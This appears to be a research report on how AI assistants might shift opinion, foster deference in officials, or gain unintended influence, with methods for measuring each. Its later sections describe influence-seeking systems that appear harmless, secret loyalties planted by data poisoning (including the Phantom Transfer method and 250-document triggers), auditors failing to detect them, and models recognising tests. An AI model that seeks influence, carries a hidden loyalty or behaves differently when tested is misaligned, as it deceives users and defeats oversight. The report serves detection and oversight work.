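A *hold-out group* is a randomly chosen set of people whom an operator keeps from using a system so that researchers can measure its effect on everyone else. Few operators would withhold their product from a million randomly chosen customers, but software companies already test updates on random subsets of users. An operator could leave 1% of users on the old version for six months after each major release, and an oversight body would then survey both groups. At a 5% response rate, it would have to invite about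 272,000 people from each group to get 13,600 replies per group.

Withholding an update from some users reveals only the difference between the two versions. If both versions lean the same way, the groups will look alike. To measure the whole effect of an assistant, researchers need people who don't use it at all. They could pay a random group of volunteers to give it up for two months, although the people who accept such an offer probably rely on it least.

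*Staggered releases* can sometimes serve instead. Suppose an operator launches a feature in some regions in January and in the rest in July. If support for a policy rises from 50% to 53% in the early regions by June, and from 50% to 52% in the others, the estimated effect of the feature is

(53 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 1 point

The method assumes that opinion in the two sets of regions would otherwise have changed equally. This assumption is more likely to hold if the operator picks the launch order at random than if it launches first where regulation is lightest. The method is also expensive, since detecting a 1-point effect requires about 78,000 people in each of the four polls. If there are only two regions, a local scandal can ruin the comparison however many people the pollsters interview.

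Panels linked to usage records are more promising. An oversight body would interview the same people several times and, with their consent, record which subjects they raised with an assistant and what it told them. The records alone would not prove that the assistant changed anyone's mind, because someone who asks about housing benefits twenty times may already be reconsidering the subject and may have changed their mind anyway.

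However, the records could make a study far cheaper if users were randomly assigned to two versions of the assistant. If one user in ten raises the subject, and the whole effect falls on those users, an average effect of 0.034 standard deviations across everyone is an effect of 0.34 among those who raise it. Detecting that takes about 136 of them per group, which requires a panel of about 1,360 per group instead of 13,600. The comparison is fair as long as the version doesn't influence who raises the subject, which researchers can ensure by classifying people according to their first question about it.

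### Testing the answers instead of the public

What an assistant writes is easier to examine than what millions of readers come to think. An auditor can ask an assistant the same question thousands of times, and the results contain no noise from opinion polls, rents or election campaigns.

CITP ran an audit of this kind just before the 2026 midterm elections. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each user sent the same political questions through their own account, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated the slant of each answer, with no indication of whether memory had been on.

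With memory on, the chatbot's answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. This shift is small, about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and the results are preliminary. The judges found only 2 outright recommendations among 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since CITP found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

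If an assistant slants its answers toward each user's existing politics, most audits would miss it because they query the model through a programming interface, with no user history. Polls would tend to miss the effects too, because making Democrats slightly more Democratic and Republicans slightly more Republican may not move the national average. An analyst would have to track the gap between the parties.

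To call an answer slanted, an auditor needs some idea of a neutral one, and people disagree about what is neutral. Comparing a system's answers before and after an update avoids much of this argument, because the auditor can see that the answers changed without deciding which were right. The housing ministry could do this with its consultation summaries. If the share of summaries that list cost before fairness rises from 50% to 60%, about 390 summaries from each version are enough to detect the change.

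A political slant in a model's answers doesn't show that readers adopt it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) measured models' political positions and then tested whether talking to the models changed people's views. Models explicitly told to argue for a side had a large effect, but those without such instructions had no detectable effect. The latter result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. An oversight body that raised an alarm over every measurable slant would therefore produce many false positives.

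The best approach is probably to measure three things separately and multiply the results. An audit can measure the slant, usage records can show how many people encounter it, and a small experiment can estimate how far it shifts their opinions. If 20% of users ask about housing benefits in a year and a slanted answer shifts their opinions by 2 points, average opinion among all users shifts by 0.4 points. No affordable survey could detect this directly. The estimate ignores effects that spread from users to other people, but the oversight body would know which of its three numbers was least reliable and could improve that one first.

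### Too weak to worry about, or untested?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk that AI poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) likewise thinks persuasive ability may be hard to turn into meaningful real-world influence. The experiment supports both views, because its covert chatbot moved opinion by only about a point over eight weeks, despite having a purpose and a target. An ordinary assistant that leans one way by accident should have a smaller effect.

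A shift of one percentage point may still matter. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on recent experiments, puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point, and campaigns spend heavily to get it. One per cent of a billion users is 10 million people, but that figure applies only if the same lean reaches all billion users on a subject they ask about. Rival assistants may lean in different directions and partly cancel out. But if developers train on much the same text, their assistants may share a lean that no company chose.

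Whether surveys could show a shift depends largely on whether small effects add up. Suppose a covert slant moves opinion by 1 point every eight weeks. If nothing fades, the total reaches 6.5 points in a year. If half of the accumulated shift fades every eight weeks, the total levels off at about 2 points. The follow-up studies found that most of the effect of a single conversation disappears within months, which makes the lower figure more plausible. But none of them tested repeated conversations, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list as a question for future research.

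The covert experiment also covered only one economic policy, and participants already had a view on it that the chatbot could oppose. People often ask AI about things on which they have no settled opinion. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund, the share who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference, so disclosure may protect people less here than in political conversations. The experiment used an assigned task with an immediate decision, and it doesn't show that anyone's views changed for long. But a ministry that asks an assistant how to rank the objections to a housing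 plan is in a similar position, because it acts on the answer before any effect can fade.

The evidence suggests that covert persuasion is weak on familiar political questions over a few months, but there is hardly any evidence about obscure questions over several years. A useful next experiment would randomly assign users to one of two versions of an assistant that differ only in how they treat a subject few people have thought about, such as the rules for allocating social housing. It should follow the users for a year or more, record how often the subject comes up, and measure both their opinions and the real decisions they make.

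## What can records of AI use show about people handing over judgement?

An assistant can gain influence over people without changing any of their opinions. Suppose an official in the housing ministry believes that families with young children should come first. In the first year, he decides each application himself and then looks at the assistant's proposal. By the third year, he glances at the proposal and approves it. A survey would find that his opinions hadn't changed, but a new default setting in the assistant would now change his decisions.

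*Deference* means accepting an AI system's judgement without forming or checking one's own. It changes who does the thinking, so evidence of it is more likely to be in chat logs, official documents and case files than in opinion polls.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable Claude model then rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", on their potential for three kinds of distortion.

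| Kind of distortion | What could happen | Example of a severe case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reality | The user comes to believe something false | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Action | The user leaves decisions or actions that depend on personal values to the AI | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

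Reality distortion is mostly a change in what people think, while the other two are closer to deference. In a typical case of action distortion, users asked what to say to a romantic interest and apparently sent Claude's text word for word.

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Severe potential for the other two was rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

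The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018%, but none for value judgement distortion. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

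The ratings don't measure deference directly. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone can be harmless, and their scale gives help with technical or low-stakes tasks the lowest rating for action distortion, so it would miss a programmer who has stopped reading the code. They also rated each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether the same person was asking the AI to make more decisions each month.

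To look for a trend, they rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It rose partly because people discussed personal subjects more often, but it also rose within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, although the rise was too gradual for the releases to explain all of it.

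The rise could also come from a change in who gives feedback. Suppose 3 of every 100 rated conversations are worrying and another 40 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes, only 60 rated conversations remain, and the worrying share rises from 3% to 5% although nobody has become more deferential.

Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. But approval was well below average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to detect deference, and a company that trained its models on these ratings could end up encouraging it. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that it did little to encourage or discourage such behaviour.

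The study covers one company's product, and two of its four authors work for that company. The study's classifier usually came within one severity level of human raters, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The rates are best read as rough estimates for consumer use of Claude in one week of December, and they don't cover use by ministries.

### A loop between users and a model

Deference could have larger effects if the AI system also learns from the people who defer to it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that users and a model can reinforce each other's beliefs until a whole population is confident of something false. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean a belief that people can no longer correct, rather than a supplier they can't leave.

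In the model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, the AI and every user make a new, imperfect measurement. The AI also takes account of each user's current estimate, with trust λ₁. Each user takes account of the AI's estimate, with trust λ₂, but users don't talk to each other. Trust of 0 means ignoring the other's estimate, and trust of 1 means treating it as equal to one's own.

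Qiu and colleagues put these numbers in a *trust matrix*, with a row for each listener and a column for each source. The AI's row has λ₁ in every user's column, each user's row has λ₂ in the AI's column, and all other entries are 0. If a is the AI's confidence, h is each user's confidence and p is the confidence that their own measurements justify, the matrix gives

new a = p + (N − 1)λ₁h

new h = p + λ₂a

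Substituting the second equation into the first gives the AI's confidence two rounds later:

later a = (confidence from measurements) + (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ × (earlier a)

Each trip from the AI to the users and back therefore multiplies the old confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this number is below 1, the echo fades and the measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors become permanent. The threshold is

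(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

With one AI and 100 users, N is 101. If both kinds of trust are 0.08, the product is 100 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64, and about 1% of the original confidence remains after ten trips. If both are 0.12, the product is 1.44, and the confidence grows to 38 times its original strength after ten trips. The group then settles on a false answer, even though each user discounts the AI's confidence by 88%.

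Qiu and colleagues' result depends on each user treating the AI as an independent source, although its answer already contains that user's earlier view. This is plausible, since chatbot users are rarely told whose opinions shaped an answer. But even if all 100 users subtracted their own contribution from the AI's answer, the product would fall only from 1.44 to 99 × 0.12 × 0.12, or about 1.43, because the answer would still contain the views of the other 99, which the AI's earlier answers had already influenced. The AI's developer could break the loop by learning only from what users thought before they consulted the AI, but this would be hard to separate from what they thought afterwards.

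The threshold is also probably harder to cross than it looks. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 on each side would be enough, but an AI with that many users would probably give each one less weight than an AI with a hundred would. If it averages their views, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂, so lock-in requires users to trust the AI more than themselves. Real models also learn from sources other than their users' opinions, and people sometimes check facts.

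If the housing ministry's assistant had learned from past briefings, the ministry could test the independence assumption by telling a random half of its officials that the assistant's advice partly repeats their colleagues' views. If those officials then became less confident in the advice, they had probably been treating it as an independent second opinion.

### Did users' ideas become less varied?

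Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 software agents, each running on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model. The agents held views on four topics from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that, unknown to them, drew its views from theirs. On every topic, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the agents and the authority were all copies of the same model, which may have made agreement much easier than among people.

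Evidence from real users is more mixed. WildChat is a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on ideas related to morality, politics or religion. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three of the switches to a newer GPT version that they could test. A gradual change in who used the site shouldn't cause sudden changes on those dates.

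But over the whole year, diversity on these subjects fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Results for the third switch also depended on the measure, and one measure pointed to an increase that could have been due to chance. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six estimates suggested that new versions reduced diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

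Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops happened. A new version that declined more political questions could also narrow what people ask, without changing what they believe. Showing a feedback loop would require knowing what the new version had learned from users, which WildChat doesn't include.

### AI wording in official texts

Language models use certain words and phrases more often than people do, so software can estimate whether a model wrote part of a document. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on older parliamentary texts and AI-written versions of them. They then examined 4,209 written statements from the UK Parliament and 13,565 motions from the Swedish Parliament.

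| Texts flagged as AI-written | Before public chatbots (false positives) | Latest period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK statements, at least one paragraph | 2.4% in 2021 | 15.5% in early 2026 |
| UK statements, text as a whole | 0.1% in 2021 | 2.1% in early 2026 |
| Swedish motions, at least one paragraph | 1.0% in 2021–22 | 9.4% in 2025–26 |
| Swedish motions, text as a whole | 0.03% in 2021–22 | 6.5% in 2025–26 |

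Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reports that the researchers found no text that disclosed the use of AI, and no significant differences between political parties.

The US Congress seems to use AI mostly for the texts that matter least. Decker ran a commercial detector called Pangram on the Congressional Record for *Who Uses AI in Congress?*. It classified about 3% of floor speeches as largely AI-written, compared with 26% of "extensions of remarks", the written additions in which members often congratulate people. He found no change in the political leaning of substantive bills. The analysis was informal, and Decker withdrew another result, on staff who move between offices, after finding an error.

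*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) used the same detector, Pangram, on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese sources. Four sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing by 2026. Pangram flagged an average of 10% of the text in a US Army journal. It flagged nothing in news from the White House science office (only five items that year) or in AI-related documents from the Federal Register, which publishes federal rules. The highest Chinese figure was 13%, for the internet regulator that writes many of the country's AI rules. The comparison between countries is shaky because little independent evidence exists on how well Pangram works in Chinese. Pangram's maker also helped fund the study.

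AI wording is weak evidence of deference. A chatbot leaves a clear trace when it tidies the statement of a minister who made every decision herself, but none when an official asks it which objection matters most and writes up its answer in his own words. People can also check heavily AI-drafted text closely. A person quoted by Gizmodo said the lawyers who draft bills for the House of Representatives spend more time fixing AI-written bills than they would need to write them from scratch.

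### How often do officials overrule AI?

An *override rate* is the share of an AI system's recommendations that people reject. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes the first randomised field trial, which had a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw a risk-assessment tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw no recommendations. In another study in the review, of sentencing in Virginia, the tool's influence declined over time. The review reports no evidence of over-reliance so far. But these tools produce risk scores, and people may find it harder to overrule an assistant that writes a full, well-argued proposal.

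Agreement alone doesn't show influence, so the 70% figure needs a comparison. Suppose officials in the housing ministry accept 90% of the assistant's proposals. A hold-out group decides similar cases without seeing what the assistant proposed, and its decisions match the assistant's proposals 80% of the time. Seeing the proposals then raises agreement by 10 percentage points, which is a much better estimate of the assistant's influence than 90%.

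Some of that influence may be good, because officials should change their minds when the assistant has noticed something they missed. The ministry could test whether officials still check the proposals by planting 200 wrong ones a year and correcting any that officials approve before they affect an applicant. If officials caught 120 in the first year and only 70 equally obvious ones in the third, they would be checking less.

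Override rates also change for reasons unrelated to trust. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) found that caseworkers at a homelessness service in St. Louis shifted their overrides towards whichever kind of housing had free places, and departed from the usual rule most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. The researchers reconstructed that rule from past decisions, so the caseworkers weren't rejecting live AI advice. Still, a ministry that compared override rates in a quiet April and a crowded December could easily mistake a housing shortage for growing deference to AI.

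Overrides can be valuable even when the AI is useful. In a field experiment in child protection, *Better Together?* (2025) found that an algorithm helped workers investigate Black children less often, especially those it scored as low risk. The workers also prevented some of the extra scrutiny that the algorithm would have brought to Hispanic and low-income households, which they could not have done if they had accepted every recommendation.

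### What people can still do without help

People who have lost a skill, or never learned it, can't check an AI system's work even if they want to. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) reviews several studies of this problem. One compared the quality of colonoscopies before and after doctors were exposed to AI, and found that regular exposure substantially reduced their ability.

Other studies tested people who were still learning. In an experiment with 52 novice software engineers, those with AI help understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and did not work significantly faster. In a trial with almost 1,000 management consultants, those with AI did better on data science tasks but worse on questions about the skills involved. They were also more confident in the AI's abilities and less able to identify its limits, the combination most likely to lead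 to deference.

Chalkidis and Søgaard also cite surveys that link reliance on AI to less critical thinking. The surveys are weaker evidence, because people who dislike checking things may be more likely to rely on AI. None of the studies shows how much skill an official would lose over five or ten years.

Older officials at the housing ministry who have lost the skill of writing briefings might recover it with practice, but the younger ones may never have had it, because they have never started a briefing without the assistant. Each year, the ministry could ask a random sample of each group to write a briefing unaided, and have graders mark the briefings without knowing who wrote them.

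Not every lost skill matters. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The ministry needs to test the skills officials would use to catch a mistake, such as noticing that a summary has left out half the complaints about fairness.

### Who holds the records

Outsiders can obtain some of these measures on their own, but operators or the offices that use AI hold the most informative ones.

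| Measure | Who can obtain it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI wording in published documents | Anyone | Shows who drafted, not who decided |
| A chatbot's answers in test conversations | Anyone with an account | Leaves out how real users respond |
| Public chat collections such as WildChat | Anyone | Old models and an unusual group of users |
| Override rates | The office that uses the AI | Agreement may not be deference |
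| Planted errors and unaided work | The office that uses the AI | Takes staff time and must not harm the public |
| Private conversations, user ratings and repeat use | The operator | Rarely show what people did next |

Outsiders can best examine a chatbot's side of the exchange by running test conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) audited more than 1,000 conversation turns and found that ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o did, but still rarely pushed back against the user. It also found that the same model could behave differently in the chat product and in the programming interface.

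Outsiders may not know that some uses of AI exist. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026) found that the US tax agency had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research.

Sharma and colleagues have published their classification prompts, so other operators could rate their own conversations in the same way. But when officials in a ministry use an assistant, the operator's logs contain only their questions and the assistant's answers. The decisions are in the ministry's files, so someone would have to match the two, case by case, to find out how often officials changed an answer before signing it.

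## Could AI systems gain influence that no person is seeking?

When officials sign most of what an assistant proposes, any bias in its proposals carries over into the government's decisions, whether or not anyone chose it. There are two main accounts of how AI systems could gain influence that nobody meant them to have. In one, the systems do as they are told, and people lose influence because institutions need people less. In the other, the systems tend to act in ways that increase their own influence. Experiments have found biases in AI systems that nobody asked for, some of them large, but there is little evidence so far that these biases together give the systems power.

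### When institutions need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. People influence these systems by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, but the systems' constant need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers may matter more. This need is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

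In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work, less of the money will reach households, and companies will have less reason to care what households want. AI systems may also make more of the decisions about suppliers and investments. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision may be slower than its rivals and lose business to them. This could all happen while GDP rises and most people get richer, which would make it hard to notice.

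Culture has similarly depended on people to spread ideas, so ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them tended to disappear along with those communities. AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise ideas, so an idea might spread because it suits them. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then get even another company's model to adopt the persona. The harm was small, but the persona persisted without anyone setting out to preserve it.

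States need people to pay taxes and to serve as officials and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect revenue from AI to have the same effect. Soldiers can also refuse an order, and officials can apply a harsh rule gently. In the housing ministry, a caseworker who thinks a new rule is cruel might complain to her manager or look for an exception. An AI assistant that applies the rule exactly as written removes this check, even if it has no bias of its own.

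Using one of these systems to repair another can create new dependencies. Suppose a government replaces lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. Citizens then depend on the state for their living, and the state depends on the AI companies for its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Meanwhile, the companies can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion.

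### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the fullest criticism of this argument. He thinks such scenarios treat technology as developing on its own while the public looks on. They include feedback loops that make things worse but none that slow the process down. Disruptive technology has provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, since the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions.

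The American votes against data centres in November 2026 give him some support. But those votes were about large, visible buildings, and nobody holds a vote on whether a caseworker should read an application before the assistant does.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people wouldn't stop the process even if they noticed it, because resisting would put them at a competitive disadvantage. A country that limits AI might keep control of its own institutions but fall behind countries that don't. This is plausible where AI gives a large advantage, as it may in war or finance. It is less convincing for an assistant that saves each official an hour a week, which a ministry could give up without falling far behind. Jedlička is a little unfair to say that Kulveit and colleagues largely leave out collective action, because they do discuss regulation, taxes and cultural norms. However, they mostly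 assert that these remedies will fail, without showing why.

Critics also ask what would sustain the process for decades. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes that governments attend to visible crises and neglect slow problems. Each crisis pulls experts away from long-term work, until too few remain to challenge what the AI systems recommend. In his simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some common safeguards. These numbers depend on his assumptions, not on data from real governments, so they aren't forecasts. But an audit office could check the step about experts by counting how many of a ministry's long-term analysts each crisis takes away and how many return.

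Jedlička accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out. The two sides disagree mainly about whether resistance would come early enough for institutions to act on it.

### Systems that gather influence

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a different route, in which training tries out a vast number of strategies and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would also score well, because doing a job well is a good way to be given more responsibility. Tests for trustworthiness might not help much, since they would favour the systems best at seeming trustworthy.

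Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. One reason to expect influence-seeking to be common is that influence is useful for many goals, whereas the goal the developers intend is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might settle on roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

In the early stages, he expects these systems to make themselves useful and look harmless, for instance by giving sensible policy advice so that people consult them more. An excellent ordinary assistant would do the same, so growing use is not evidence either way. A better test would use cases where good advice would lead people to use the assistant less. The housing ministry could describe twenty tasks, including some that a caseworker or a cheap database would clearly do better, and count how often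 the assistant recommends itself.

Someone could also train a tendency of this kind into a model on purpose. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a *secret loyalty* as a model's deliberately instilled disposition to advance a particular actor's interests without its users or auditors knowing. In this case a person does seek influence, but the model exercises it, and outsiders may mistake it for an accidental bias. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) list states, insiders at AI companies, terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents as possible attackers. They cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A loyalty that guides a model across many situations would probably take more. Banerjee and Aarne also judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for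 anyone.

The closest case in a widely used product may have been an accident. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, searched for Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who made it. If so, Musk gained some influence over the answers without seeking it.

### Leans that nobody requested

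The best-studied AI bias that nobody asked for is a preference for text written by AI. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave a model two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by an AI, and asked which product to choose. They adapted this method from studies of job discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. The expanded version of the paper, published in 2025, covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films.

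Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the original study's 21,828 valid choices in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. For products, each of the five models tested chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The difference is very large, but the human judges were a small group of research assistants. The results for scientific papers are harder to interpret. In the 2024 version, people also tended to choose GPT-4's abstracts, so the models may have chosen them partly because they were better written.

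Żatuchin then tested whether each model favoured its *own* text beyond this shared preference. The estimated effect was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so there may be no effect. The study could reliably detect only effects of about 3.4 points or more.

These models are now old, but the problem seems to persist. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. This is closer to what an office would experience, although the tasks come from one organisation. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for fiction. People rated human and AI stories about equally on most measures, but an AI judge strongly favoured the AI stories, even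 though no labels showed who had written them.

Self-preference doesn't show that the models are loyal to themselves or to each other. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four earlier papers on self-preference and found that the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the effect. A judge that can't tell which answer is better makes mistakes, and some of them happen to favour its own answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models judge sets of requirements for a story. Self-preference disappeared when the models judged blind. When the researchers added labels, the models gave higher scores to whatever carried their own name, even if another model had produced it.

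Labels can also work against AI. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that judges scored texts higher under human names than under AI model names. So AI-style prose may raise a text's score while an AI byline lowers it. If so, a human applicant would do best to have AI write the application and submit it under their own name.

This lean could therefore create influence without a demand. If the housing ministry's assistant ranks consultation responses, it might place a landlord's polished AI draft above a tenant's own letter. Tenants' groups would then learn to use AI too, and AI companies would gain users without trying to win them. None of the experiments shows that this has happened in a ministry, or that one company would gain more than another. Some leans also affect the content itself. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a model that was supposed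 only to improve people's posts also shifted the posts' political stance slightly.

AI systems can also gain defenders. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o campaigned publicly for its return, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. They campaigned again before OpenAI was due to retire it a second time in February 2026, but OpenAI went ahead.

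The first campaign changed a company's decision, and the company could probably have retired a less likeable model without protest, so GPT-4o had some influence. But there is no sign that it sought defenders, and viewers also petition to save television programmes. The campaigns don't show how common the attachment was either, because users who didn't mind losing the model had no reason to say so. Jedlička expects attachment to turn some people into advocates for AI, while others come to resent its limits on their freedom. To see whether attachment affects politics, an oversight body could survey people about proposed chatbot rules and ask how they would feel if their own chatbot disappeared.

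### Finding a small lean in thousands of answers

Suppose the housing ministry's assistant compares bids from two builders, A and B. Testers could write pairs of bids and swap the builders' names on half the tests, so that differences in quality cancel out. They would also need to swap the order of the bids, because some models tend to choose whichever comes first. In one run that Żatuchin examined, a model chose the first text 92% of the time. An assistant that favors neither builder should then recommend each one half the time.

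If the assistant recommends A 52% of the time, no single answer will look odd. But testers can run each test on a fresh copy of the model, and the lean toward A becomes visible as the answers accumulate.

| Number of tests | Expected recommendations for A with a 52% lean | Usual range with no lean (95% of the time) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 52 | 40 to 60 |
| 1,000 | 520 | 469 to 531 |
| 10,000 | 5,200 | 4,902 to 5,098 |

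About 4,900 tests would give an 80% chance of detecting this lean. It is worth detecting because every copy of the model shares it, whereas officials comparing bids have different personal leanings that partly cancel out. Over 10,000 contracts between equally good bidders, copies of the model would give A about 200 more than its fair share.

Testers need many different cases as well as many answers. When Żatuchin treated every choice as independent, the models appeared to favour their own text by far more than chance could explain, but the result disappeared once he allowed for the variation between different pairings of writer and judge. The same could happen with the bids. Suppose the lean averages 2 points but varies from case to case, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Running 100 cases 100 times each gives a margin of error of about 2.2 points, which is larger than the lean itself.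 Running 2,000 cases five times each takes the same 10,000 answers but halves the margin to about 1.1 points.

Testing is harder when nobody knows who might benefit. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates about 25 high-priority candidates, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 counting everyone with access to the training systems. If testers tried 1,000 names at the usual 5% threshold, they would get about 50 false positives. A threshold strict enough to prevent these would require about 15,000 answers per name instead of 4,900, or 15 million in total, so it makes sense to start with the 25 high-priority candidates.

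If the model leans towards builder A, that also doesn't mean someone planted the preference, because the model may have absorbed A's good reputation from its training text. Testers can check this by comparing A with a builder of similar size and reputation, and by sending the same cases to older versions of the model. If the lean first appears after a particular update, investigators will know which training changes to look at.

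Some loyalties would escape these tests. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* says outside testing could probably catch a secret loyalty today, but warns that this may change. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a less encouraging experiment, in which Lamerton and Roger trained small models to favour someone only under specific conditions. Auditors with realistic access couldn't tell these models from normal ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew the general form of the loyalty. A loyalty that narrow would affect fewer decisions, but they might be the important ones. Models can sometimes recognise a test, so real past cases are probably better test material than invented ones.

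### Other developers' models and the inside of a model

Comparing models from different developers is a useful further check. Someone who plants a loyalty in one company's model probably can't plant the same one everywhere, so if three models assess the same bids and only one favours A, that model needs investigating. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* explains that this check could fail if one actor reached every developer, or if one company got so far ahead that no rival's model could check its work. According to the article, the second situation is more likely than not.

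The comparison also misses any bias that the developers' models share. All five models in Żatuchin's analysis favoured GPT-4's product descriptions, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed the bias. Influence-seeking might be shared too, if ordinary training tends to produce it. To find a shared bias, the ministry would have to compare the models with people, which means keeping enough staff who can still assess a bid without AI help.

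Investigators can also look for the cause of a lean in the training data, if the developer lets them. The data used to plant a loyalty might mention the person it serves, but might not. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which researchers told one model to love the United Kingdom, collected its answers to unrelated questions and removed every open reference to the country. Other models trained on these answers still became pro-British. Even an AI judge that knew how the attack worked couldn't filter out the harmful examples. But liking a country is much simpler than scheming on its behalf, and nobody has shown that the method can make a model scheme.

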